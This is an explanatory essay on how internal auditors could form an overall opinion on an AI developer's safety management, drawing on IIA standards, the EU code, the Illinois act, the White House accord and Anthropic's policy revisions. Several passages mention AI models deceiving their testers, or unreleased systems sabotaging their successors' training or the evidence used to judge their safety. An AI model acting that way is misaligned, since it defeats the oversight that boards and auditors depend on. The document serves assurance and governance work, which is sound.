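# Forming an overall audit opinion on how an AI developer manages safety

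## What an overall opinion is and who asks for one on AI safety

An overall audit opinion is an auditor's single judgement, based on many separate audits, of whether an organisation's governance, risk management and controls worked over a stated period. The practice comes from internal auditing, in which auditors work inside an organisation and report to its board. Boards and managers were already asking for such broad opinions in 2009, when the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets the profession's international standards, issued a guide on forming them.

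An overall audit opinion on an AI developer would cover its safety management, meaning the policies, decisions and controls the company uses to keep the risks from its AI systems within stated limits. This is broader than a test of any one model and includes who may approve a release, how the company protects its models from theft, what happens after an incident, and whether staff follow the company's safety framework (its published rules on which AI capabilities or risks require which safeguards). A European code of practice, an Illinois statute and an accord between the White House and six technology companies now all call for some form of assurance over this work, but their requirements differ.

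### The basic terms

An independent examiner provides assurance by checking a claim and reporting the result to someone who would otherwise have to take the claim on trust. Suppose an invented AI company, the example developer, tells its board that it tests every new model for dangerous capabilities before release. An auditor who compares the test records with the release dates and reports the result to the board has provided assurance. If the same auditor helps the safety team design a better testing process, that work is advice and gives the board no assurance. The Institute of Internal Auditors' guide *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services* (December 2025) recommends that auditors keep the words "audit" and "assurance" out of reports on advisory work, because readers may otherwise misjudge how much checking was done.

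An audit compares something with criteria, the rules or standards by which the auditor judges it. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett points out that people use "internal audit" in two ways. In corporate governance it means a team, independent of senior management, that evaluates a company's risk management, control and governance and reports to the board. Elsewhere it can mean any audit a company carries out on itself. Overall opinions come from the head of the independent team, the chief audit executive. An external auditor is outside the organisation, like the accounting firm that checks a company's financial statements against an accounting standard. Schuett also counts METR as an external auditor because OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned it to evaluate their models, although METR regards itself as a research organisation.

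The example developer's auditors divide its safety work into eight auditable units, each a process, system or team that a single audit can cover. One unit is the protection of model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a model.

An engagement is one planned audit with its own objective, scope and report, such as an audit of who could copy the weights between January and June. A finding is a gap between what the criteria require and what the auditors observe. For example, company policy might require managers to cancel a contractor's access on the day the contract ends, but the auditors discover that twelve former contractors can still log in. The auditors then rate the finding, commonly as high, medium or low, by weighing how likely the risk is and how much damage it could do. The engagement conclusion is their judgement on the whole activity audited, such as "Controls over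 access to model weights need improvement." The overall opinion comes last and covers all eight units, such as "The company's safety management in 2026 needs improvement."

The guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) gives a comparable example from banking. Three engagements in a retail banking division, on branch operations, lending and compliance, each produced their own findings and conclusions. Together, these showed weak controls over customers' private data in all three areas. The chief audit executive also took account of regulators' findings and rated the division's controls over data privacy "unsatisfactory". The IIA leaves much of the method for combining several conclusions into one rating to professional judgement.

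Opinions also differ in how much confidence they offer. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute confidence, and it requires enough evidence for a positive statement such as "controls over model weights operated effectively throughout the year". Limited assurance rests on less work or less access, and auditors usually word it negatively, as in "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the controls failed." An auditor who interviewed two managers and read one policy could truthfully write that sentence, so readers need to know how thoroughly the auditor looked. The term "reasonable assurance" can be confusing because one sample conclusion in the IIA's guide uses it to describe how well a company's controls protect against system failures, rather than how strong the auditor's evidence is.

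### What the professional standards require

Until the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) rewrote its standards in 2024, Standard 2450 governed overall opinions. The State Internal Audit Advisory Board's *Internal Auditing Standards and Requirements in the State of Illinois Review Course* reproduces the 2017 text in full. Standard 11.3 of the Global Internal Audit Standards replaced it, and uses the phrase "conclusion at the level of the business unit or organization" instead of "overall opinion". The IIA (2024) mapped each element of the old rule to its nearest equivalent in the new one.

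| Element | Standard 2450 (2017) | Standard 11.3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The organisation's strategies, objectives and risks; the expectations of senior management, the board and other stakeholders | No equivalent clause; stakeholders' expectations appear as one possible reason for making a conclusion |
| Quality of the supporting information | Sufficient, reliable, relevant and useful | Relevant, reliable and sufficient |
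| Request | No such item | A summary of the request |
| Scope | The scope, including the time period | The scope, including the time period |
| Scope limitations | A separate item | Part of the item on scope |
| Other work | Consideration of all related projects, including reliance on other assurance providers | Disclosure of reliance on other assurance providers, if any |
| Evidence | A summary of the supporting information | A summary of the supporting information |
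| Criteria | The risk or control framework or other criteria | The criteria, for example a governance framework or a risk and control framework |
| Verdict | The opinion, judgement or conclusion reached | No separate item; a general duty to communicate results covers it |
| Unfavourable verdict | The reasons for it | No separate clause |

Most of the old list remains. Dropping the word "useful" changes little. The duty to weigh strategies, objectives and risks now comes earlier in the process, because a separate standard requires the chief audit executive to base the annual audit plan on a documented assessment of all three.

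Losing the clause on "all related projects" is more serious. Under the old wording, an auditor who had carried out nine relevant audits could not quietly base an opinion on only the eight that went well. Standard 11.3 requires a summary of the information that supports the conclusion, which is a weaker safeguard against selective use of audits. The guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) restores the clause only as advice that auditors "should" consider all relevant engagements. The IIA uses "should" for preferred practices and "must" for requirements.

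The sentence requiring reasons for an unfavourable opinion is also gone. In its mapping, the Institute of Internal Auditors pairs it with the criteria and the summary of supporting information, apparently because a reader who has both can work out why the opinion was unfavourable. That may be true of a short opinion based on one obvious failure, but with eight units and dozens of findings, even a complete summary can leave the board unsure which failure led to the opinion. A chief audit executive at an AI developer would do well to keep following the old rule.

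The one clear addition is the summary of the request, which records who wanted the opinion and what they wanted to know. A board worried about catastrophic misuse and a regulator checking compliance with a statute could ask the same auditor quite different questions, and an outsider reading the opinion needs to know which question the auditor was answering.

Neither edition makes an overall opinion compulsory. Standard 2450 applied only once an auditor had decided to issue one. Under Standard 11.3, the chief audit executive "may be required" to reach such a conclusion because of industry requirements, laws or regulations, or because the board, senior management or other stakeholders expect it. Every individual assurance engagement, however, must end in a conclusion on the activity under review. A report without one must disclose that it departs from the standards and explain why and with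 what effect.

A third duty falls between these two and concerns what the IIA calls themes, which are patterns that appear only when an auditor reads several engagements together. Standard 11.3 requires a chief audit executive who identifies a theme in governance, risk management or control to communicate it to the board and senior management in a timely way. If the auditors at the example developer found that engineers in five of the eight units were skipping sign-offs to meet release dates, the chief audit executive would have to tell the board even if nobody had requested an overall opinion.

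In practice, the board decides whether internal audit gives an overall opinion. The chief audit executive must understand what the board expects, and the IIA's guide recommends discussing explicitly during annual planning which conclusions the board wants and at what level of assurance. Some regulators and governing bodies require an annual overall conclusion on internal controls. If no such rule applies and the board does not ask for a conclusion, the standards do not require one. ACCA's *Standard 2400 Communicating results*, an accountancy body's commentary on the former standards, notes that they also left the format and terminology of overall opinions to the head of internal audit.

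The guidance under the standards has changed too. A December 2025 guide, dated the 23rd by IIA Netherlands' *Global Practice Guide* (2025), supersedes the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Formulating and Expressing Internal Audit Opinions* (2009), which the IIA now marks as a historical reference. The 2009 guide divided opinions into "macro", for the organisation as a whole, and "micro", for a component of it. Its examples show that breadth of work matters as much as the subject. An opinion on compliance with health and safety law across several countries or subsidiaries is macro, while one on compliance with data privacy law is micro if the auditors did the work in only one or a few business units. The distinction is still useful for AI. An auditor who examined one laboratory's release process and then gave an opinion on "AI safety at the company" would be presenting a micro opinion as a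 macro one.

### Why a board would want one judgement

Schuett makes the fullest argument for internal audit at AI developers, starting with the board's position. The board is responsible for overseeing risk, but its non-executive directors work part-time and depend for information on the executives who manage that risk. Those executives may tell them what the directors would like to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. Internal audit gives the board a separate source of information. The chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive reports how far the board can trust those figures.

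Schuett illustrates the danger with OpenAI, whose directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information from them. Many details were not public when Schuett wrote, and he finds it hard to tell what, if anything, an internal audit team would have changed. Still, the case shows how much can depend on what a board knows. Boards at these companies also make decisions that most boards never face. Under OpenAI's safety framework, for instance, the directors can overrule management on certain safety decisions.

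Internal auditors could also find weaknesses that the people running a process miss or prefer to overlook. Schuett gives the example of model evaluations, which developers use to test for dangerous capabilities. A developer may never test for some capability, so auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests and compare them with those of other firms. Laboratory results may predict little about behaviour in the real world, and auditors could check this by trying to forecast later results from an early set. The people who build a model often evaluate it as well and have a strong incentive to play down worrying results, so auditors could sit in on the discussions and challenge the interpretation. Most tests record only what a model does, so a model that could deceive its testers would make them unreliable. Auditors with enough technical skill could test for that ability directly.

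Schuett's point about safety frameworks is the most relevant to an overall opinion. The frameworks he examined, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all contained commitments to pause development or deployment if safeguards fell short of a model's capabilities. A pause would cost the company a great deal, so those who judge the safeguards have a strong motive to find them adequate and may only appear to follow the framework. Auditors who attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents are more likely to notice this. Schuett adds that internal audit could receive reports from whistleblowers, who might trust a team outside the management chain and could speak to it without making sensitive information public. He concedes that this is not a typical job for internal auditors.

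All of this supports having the team, but the case for a single opinion needs a further argument, which Schuett partly supplies. Boards often receive reports from compliance staff, security staff, external auditors and others, who use different vocabularies and cover different scopes. Corporate governance researchers call the result "assurance fatigue", and it can occur even when nobody covers some areas. Schuett imagines a board that believes the company's safety framework is effective, without knowing that the company never implemented parts of it. Each report that board receives might be accurate. To prevent this, he recommends that assurance providers use common terms and thresholds and, where appropriate, submit integrated reports instead of separate ones. An overall opinion goes further than an integrated report because somebody has to sign a verdict. That seems a real gain for a board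 deciding whether to allow a release, provided its members don't treat the verdict as a reason to skip the underlying reports.

Schuett admits that internal audit has three limits. First, it adds friction, because senior researchers may find it bureaucratic and a flaw in a risk assessment could delay a release by weeks or months. He thinks such a delay can also benefit the company, and notes that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Second, senior managers can informally capture an audit team even if it is formally independent, so he considers external auditors, independent red teams (groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses) and ethics boards necessary complements. Third, the benefits depend on the individuals involved, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI.

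Schuett concludes that these limits do not outweigh the benefits. That seems right for an audit team in general, since a rich company can tolerate the friction. Capture and scarce expertise are harder to dismiss when the team produces an overall opinion. If a captured team writes eight separate reports, a sceptical director still has details to question, but there is much less to question if a captured chief audit executive signs one favourable sentence. Schuett also notes that audit methods for frontier AI did not yet exist when he wrote and could quickly go out of date. He adds a concern from the literature on external audit, that an organisation may gain more from appearing to undergo an audit than from the audit itself.

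As of 2024, he found no sign in public information that the leading developers had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team, and he found hardly any outside assurance of their internal governance. He did not expect voluntary adoption to be enough and thought regulation would eventually be necessary.

### Who now asks for assurance

Schuett observed that the EU's AI Act contains no rules on internal audit, but that the accompanying code of practice might. Commitment 8 in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers responsibility for risk inside the company. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must clearly assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. A developer that signs must therefore name someone whose job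 is assurance, but this does not oblige that person to give a single opinion on the whole system.

The code also requires a Safety and Security Model Report before release, documenting risks, mitigations and external evaluations. The developer writes this report itself, and it covers a particular model. A board or regulator could read many of these reports without learning whether the company's incident process works. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, and the code's safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers of the most advanced models.

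Illinois has gone furthest in law. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. California and New York had already imposed transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and Illinois added a duty to hire an independent third party to audit compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires such an audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit duty does not begin until January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins.

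The act requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and update it every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the topics a framework must address: assessment and mitigation of catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the risks of using frontier models inside the company. The act also sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, retaining and publishing audit results. This arrangement comes closer to an overall opinion than anything in the European code, because it has an annual cycle, an independent auditor and a framework that spans most of the company's safety work.

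The audit is narrower than an overall opinion, however. Before the governor signed the bill, lawyers at Akerman described the audit as a check on whether developers follow their own stated protocols. Because the developer writes most of the criteria, a company that promised little and did exactly that could receive a cleaner report than one that promised a great deal and fell slightly short. The mandatory topics reduce this problem, but a developer can still address a topic weakly. An overall opinion in the IIA's sense would also cover whether the arrangements are effective. Under the IIA's standards, an auditor who finds the company's criteria inadequate must work out better ones with the board or senior management.

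The most recent text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. It is one page long and consists of four layers of "controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the wording of each. Under the accord, a company commits itself to:

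1. implement internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
2. empower an internal team to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems;
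3. work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on independent assessments of the same question;
4. designate an independent committee of the board to receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors and evaluators, and to ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The structure is familiar from banking. The internal team resembles the internal audit function that Schuett wanted, but the accord does not place it outside management's control, and internal audit is useful to a board because it has that independence. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also loose enough that a company could hire an organisation to test its models and count the third layer as done, even if nobody from outside had looked at how the company makes decisions.

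The phrase "operating as intended" also narrows the work, because auditors routinely distinguish a control's design from its operation. A filter designed to block 60 per cent of dangerous requests operates as intended if it blocks 60 per cent. Under the accord, neither the internal team nor the external auditor is asked to judge whether 60 per cent is adequate.

The accord has little legal force. An analysis in the National Law Review explains that it creates no regulatory requirement, carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. It sets no auditor qualifications or independence standards, testing methods, reporting requirements or duty to publish the results, so the public may have to rely on what the companies choose to disclose. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories will meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could fill some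 of these gaps. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories wrote that over time it may make sense "to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The fourth layer matters most for an overall opinion. The board committee will receive reports from several sources, and because the accord has no reporting requirements, nobody has a duty to reconcile them. An outside evaluator might find a model's safeguards strong in the same month that the internal team finds the incident process broken. Directors could try to weigh the two reports themselves, or they could tell the chief audit executive, if the company has one, that they expect a single conclusion every year. If the company follows the IIA's standards, that expectation is enough for Standard 11.3 to apply, and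 the opinion must then also record the directors' request.

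## Fixing the question, the criteria and the coverage

Once the directors have asked for one conclusion a year, the chief audit executive has to decide, before the first audit begins, what it will cover. Suppose the example developer's auditors leave this until December. In March, one team checked whether engineers had followed company policy on output classifiers, the software that blocks dangerous answers. In July, another team checked whether the incident process was good enough to contain an attack. Both reports may be sound, but the teams answered different questions, so the chief audit executive cannot combine their findings into an overall answer to either one.

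Designing an audit late also lets someone choose the question after seeing the results. External auditors have rules against this in ISAE 3000, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial statements. Before accepting the work, auditors must establish that suitable criteria exist, that readers will have access to them, that the auditors can expect to obtain the evidence, and that the work has a rational purpose. If the client restricts the work so much that the auditors expect to be unable to reach a conclusion, they must decline it unless the law requires the engagement. Later changes to the terms need a reasonable justification, and auditors cannot disregard evidence from before the change. They also cannot switch to limited assurance because they lack enough evidence for reasonable assurance.

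Internal auditors work under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards instead, but a chief audit executive could adopt these rules voluntarily. At a company where a bad result can delay a release, managers will be tempted to soften the question in November, so adopting the rules seems worthwhile.

### Adequate, followed or acceptable

A board that asks whether safety management "works" could be asking any of these questions:

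- Is the safety framework adequate, so that risks would stay within limits if everyone followed it?
- Do staff follow it?
- Is the risk that remains acceptable?

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough. A company can do well on compliance and badly on adequacy. Suppose the example developer's framework requires a test for dangerous cyber capabilities once every twelve months, and staff always run it on time. Major model releases come roughly every 110 days, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). At that pace, the company would release about three models a year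 and test only one of them, while still complying with its framework.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and reported several shortfalls, which it still lists publicly (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, which was a clear breach but probably made little difference to safety. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. That shortfall could matter more, because a weak test may make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic judged that all the shortfalls posed minimal risk. An auditor who only counted breaches would have given the late test and the weak test equal weight.

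Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a different kind of question. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. It also requires the company to explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Training in audit gives nobody special authority over how much danger a company may impose on the public, but an auditor can compare the remaining risk with a limit that the board set in advance, or report that the board never set one.

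The example developer's board therefore sets its risk limits in January. It asks the chief audit executive whether, during the calendar year, the framework was adequate to keep risks within those limits and whether staff followed it.

### Tests of suitable criteria

The auditors now need criteria, and the IAASB gives five tests for them. The failures in the last column are invented.

| Test | What the criteria must do | How a safety framework could fail |
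|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Produce information that helps the intended readers make decisions | It counts the safety tests that staff ran, but the board needs to know what they found |
| Completeness | Leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions | It covers released models only |
| Reliability | Let different auditors reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | It tells staff to consult outside experts "where appropriate" |
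| Neutrality | Produce information free from bias | The team that built a safeguard picks the tests that decide whether it works |
| Understandability | Produce information the intended readers can understand | It defines its thresholds in terms that only its researchers know |

Practitioners use professional judgement to decide how important each test is in a particular case. ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales, has a slightly different reliability test, which asks for consistency between "similarly qualified" practitioners. This wording is useful for AI because if an accountant and a machine-learning researcher read the same evaluation differently, the criteria may be fine and one of them may lack the expertise.

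The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from law, or if a recognised body of experts issued them through a transparent process and they meet the readers' needs. Criteria in a developer's own framework get no such presumption, and they are unsuitable if they would lead to a misleading report.

Reliability is probably the hardest test for these frameworks to pass. Vague descriptions of expectations do not count as suitable criteria under ISAE 3000, and Homewood and colleagues found plenty of vague language. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on capabilities and safeguards, so it would comply with that sentence whether or not it consulted anyone. OpenAI's first framework described its risk thresholds as "speculative". Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such clauses with if-then commitments that specify,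 for instance, what would trigger a consultation.

Anthropic's 2026 policy has a related difficulty. For several serious risks, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and the company concedes that actors may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. This open standard leaves room for safety methods not yet invented, but two careful auditors could read the same argument and disagree about whether it was strong.

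The European code of practice for general-purpose AI has a better claim to be established criteria, since independent experts led the drafting and the European Commission recognises it as a way to comply with the AI Act. Its reliability depends on what the auditor is checking. Gomez and colleagues explain that a signatory must assign responsibility for assurance under Commitment 8 and report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company can decide who does the work and how. Two auditors would readily agree on whether a named person and a report existed, but they would have much less basis for judging the quality of the assessment.

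ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, also comes from recognised bodies. It covers the policies, responsibilities and review cycles an organisation uses to govern its use or development of AI, so it is relevant to a board that wants to know whether the company manages AI in an orderly way. However, it applies to many kinds of organisation and lets them set their own risk criteria. It is therefore incomplete as a basis for an opinion on catastrophic risk, because a company could run every process in the standard properly and still have classifiers that fail against a determined attacker. Homewood and colleagues add that the specialist firms auditing against such standards mostly know downstream applications, not the frontier models those applications are built on.

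None of these is enough on its own for an opinion on the example developer. The chief audit executive could assess the company's specific promises against the framework, assess its management processes against the code and the ISO standard, and add criteria for whatever these omit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should be able to define their own criteria instead of only validating those the company chose. The extra criteria need the board's written agreement, since ISAE 3000 treats it as desirable for the intended readers to acknowledge that specially written criteria are suitable.

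If suitable criteria exist for only part of the subject, the auditor can report on that part, but may need to make clear that the report does not cover the whole. An auditor who discovers midway through the audit that suitable criteria are missing must consider withdrawing. If the auditor continues, they must give a qualified or adverse conclusion, or decline to give one.

### When the criteria change during the year

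Even good criteria may change before the audit period ends. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite. Four more versions followed, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8. An auditor giving an opinion on calendar year 2026 would have had to deal with six versions in little more than six months.

Some of the changes were small, but others would have changed what the auditor was testing. Version 2.2 set a threshold, AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how it had reduced them. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold,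 but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with one for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. In January, an auditor could have asked whether the evidence supported Anthropic's judgement on AI R&D-4, but by March that threshold no longer existed.

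Readers pointed out that the replacement was flawed too, because "compress two years into one" could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. These thresholds differ because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power. On April 2, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. For more than five weeks before that, two competent auditors could have applied the same sentence and reached different results. The reliability test should catch this kind of inconsistency before an engagement starts.

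In the rewrite, Anthropic also removed the commitment that had attracted the most attention. It had described the earlier policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. It now argues that pausing on its own could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace of AI development. In version 3.0, it promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a significant lead or its competitors all have strong safety measures.

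*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, compares Anthropic's old and new policies. They note that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection, and that the old promise to pause had an escape clause for cases where competitors failed to adopt equivalent safeguards. They were initially rather negative but came to prefer a candid policy to a commitment that the company would not keep. They still worry that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other developers will weaken their own policies without offering anything in return.

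An auditor can leave that argument unsettled but has to make sure the opinion discloses the change. An opinion limited to compliance would not disclose it, because a company that withdraws a promise before having to keep it has not broken it. The fairest method is probably to judge each decision against the version in force on its date, list the versions in the scope of the opinion, and report separately any change that lowered a requirement. The board could also approve its own minimum criteria in January and keep them all year. If management then rewrote the framework, the auditors would use the board's criteria to judge whether the new text was adequate.

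### Third-party compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues propose that an outside reviewer check whether a developer follows its safety framework. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commission such reviews. Homewood and colleagues break the design of a review into six choices and offer three levels of ambition for each.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
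|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm with experts in several fields |
| Evidence | High-level sources such as organisation charts and board minutes | The same, plus process records and staff interviews | The same, plus wider operational evidence and technical evidence |
| Method | Grade the framework's commitments as written | Turn key commitments into a light set of controls | Turn them into a detailed set of controls |
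| Disclosure | Acknowledge publicly that a review took place | Publish the overall result and share a summary privately | Publish a summary and share detailed results privately |
| Response to non-compliance | Delay nothing | Delay certain actions until the company complies in a few key areas | The same, for a broader set of key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The method matters most for an overall opinion, because it determines whether anyone can test the criteria. One example is a commitment to keep a model's safety case (the written argument that the model is safe enough) accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues translate this commitment into five sample controls, including two named staff who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of the threats and a meeting after every release. The reviewer tests a random set of controls for each objective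 and records any deviations.

An auditor can check "two people monitor the safety case" much more easily than "the safety case remains accurate", but the easier check may replace the harder one. Staff could hold every meeting on schedule and still miss a new attack that made the safety case wrong. The company, or a professional firm it hires, also designs the controls, so the auditor has to ask again whether they are complete and neutral.

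A reviewer could instead grade each process on a five-step maturity scale, from "reactive" to "optimized", and compare the result with a target, often the middle step. Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond a compliance review, since the company would have to define several levels of performance while compliance needs only one.

Homewood and colleagues consider the minimalist and more ambitious options within reach for a leading developer's first review. But the minimalist option would add little to an overall opinion. Organisation charts and board minutes show how managers intend to govern safety, and Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer who sees nothing else may miss gaps in compliance. If reviews are ad hoc, a company can also schedule one when the results look favourable. Annual reviews avoid that problem, although staff may behave better when they know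 a reviewer is coming.

Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, a third party reviews only the main procedural commitments, approximately every year. The review explicitly excludes "substantive outcomes". It could give the chief audit executive useful evidence on whether staff follow the framework, but evidence on whether the framework is adequate would have to come from elsewhere.

### From risk register to audit plan

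Once they have fixed the criteria, the auditors have to decide which areas to examine. Gomez and colleagues apply risk-based audit planning, an established method that directs the most effort to the areas with the most residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after controls are applied. The auditors begin by studying the company's strategy, its published commitments and how much risk its board is willing to accept.

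They then draw up a risk register, a scored list of what could go wrong. In Gomez and colleagues' invented register, a catastrophic cyberattack by an outside user, theft of model weights by a state, and help with weapons of mass destruction each score 15. An evaluation that misses a dangerous capability scores 10, and staff misuse of an unreleased model scores 8. Auditors commonly calculate such scores by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5, so 15 could represent a moderately likely event with the worst possible impact.

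For each major risk, the auditors next trace a risk pathway, the sequence of events that leads to harm. In the cyberattack example, an outside user gets a model to help with an attack. The company can stop this at several control points. Its evaluation should reveal the capability, and managers should consider the result when they decide whether to release the model. After release, classifiers should block harmful requests, monitoring should detect misuse that gets past them, and the incident team should contain it. Each control point becomes an auditable unit, and some, such as incident response, protect against several risks.

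The audit plan then schedules the units. The sample plan allocates 100 days to the cyber evaluation in the first quarter, 100 to classifiers in the second and 80 to incident response in the third. It also lists the information each audit requires, so a dispute about access can come up before the work starts. The chief audit executive normally drafts the plan, and the board or one of its committees approves it. Gomez and colleagues consider a purely annual plan too slow for frontier AI companies and regard periodic updates within the year as the minimum.

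During each audit, the team examines both the design and the operation of the controls. In one sample finding, the company had deleted conversation data under its normal retention rules before investigators could examine an incident. Gomez and colleagues rate the finding medium and suggest keeping data from flagged sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days.

The method depends heavily on the scores in the register. If managers underestimate a risk, it will get little attention in the plan, and without audits its low score will go unchallenged. In the sample register, staff misuse of unreleased models has the lowest score and no date of last assessment.

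### Model, system and governance audits

Gomez and colleagues sort auditable units into the three levels at which catastrophic risk can arise: the model, the systems around it, and the governance processes that authorise and constrain its use.

Model-level audits examine what a model can do and whether its built-in safeguards and classifiers work. They give the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities, but they need scarce experts and go out of date quickly as attackers find new techniques. On their own, they would not reveal that a thief could copy the weights and run the model without the company's classifiers.

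System-level audits cover the technical and organisational defences around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Auditors can borrow much of the method from cybersecurity. These audits can show whether the company would notice a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), but they cannot show how often jailbreaks succeed or whether managers should have released the model.

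Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions, what information they have and whether anyone can stop them. These audits are the cheapest, and their results stay current longest, but a company can have good procedures and still have broken technology. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies, but it left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

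Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of examining one part in isolation and drawing a conclusion about the whole. They recommend auditing safety and security across the organisation, including models the company uses only internally, because a model can cause harm without reaching a customer.

### The example developer's eight units

The example developer's plan includes all three levels. Its auditors rate each unit satisfactory, needs improvement or unsatisfactory.

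| Unit | Level | Month | Result | Findings or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Capability evaluation | Model | 2 | Needs improvement | One high finding |
| B. Output classifiers | Model | 3 | Satisfactory | None |
| C. Monitoring after release | System | 5 | Unsatisfactory | Two high findings |
| D. Incident response | System | 7 | Needs improvement | Two medium findings |
| E. Release decisions | Governance | 9 | Satisfactory | None |
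| F. Model-weight security | System | 6 | Satisfactory | Work of an outside assessor |
| G. Internal use of unreleased models | System and governance | – | Not audited | Access refused |
| H. Staff reporting channels | Governance | 12 | Satisfactory | One low finding |

Before anyone combines these ratings, the board needs to know how much of the company's risk the audits covered. Management might truthfully report that auditors covered "seven of eight units", or 87.5 per cent. As a measure of risk, that figure is right only if G, the unaudited unit, carries one eighth of the total. If G carries a share *g* of the risk, the audits covered 1 − *g*. For example, if G carries 40 per cent, the audits covered 60 per cent.

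The coverage figure can depend heavily on a score that perhaps nobody has checked, as the register that Gomez and colleagues invented shows. Its five scores add up to 63, and internal misuse contributes 8 points, or about 13 per cent. Suppose unit G accounts for all of that risk and the other seven units cover everything else. Coverage is then about 87 per cent, almost the same as the simple count. If a proper assessment raised the internal misuse score to 20, the total would rise to 75 and coverage would fall to 73 per cent. These percentages are rough, because a score of 20 does not mean twice the risk of a score of 10.

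There are good reasons to suspect that G's share is large. Gomez and colleagues observe that current external assurance largely omits the risks from using frontier models internally before release. Most of the example developer's other controls also start too late to help. An engineer who misuses an unreleased model need not wait for a release decision, may not encounter a customer-facing classifier and will not appear in monitoring that begins after release. Favourable results for units B and E therefore provide little reassurance about G.

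Unit G could even weaken the evidence from the units that auditors did examine. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic warns of sabotage by AI systems that a developer relies on heavily, and says that in the near term this is most likely inside major AI companies that use such systems extensively. These systems might manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. If the example developer's unreleased models help run its capability evaluations, the auditors cannot fully trust the results in unit A without knowing how the company controls those models.

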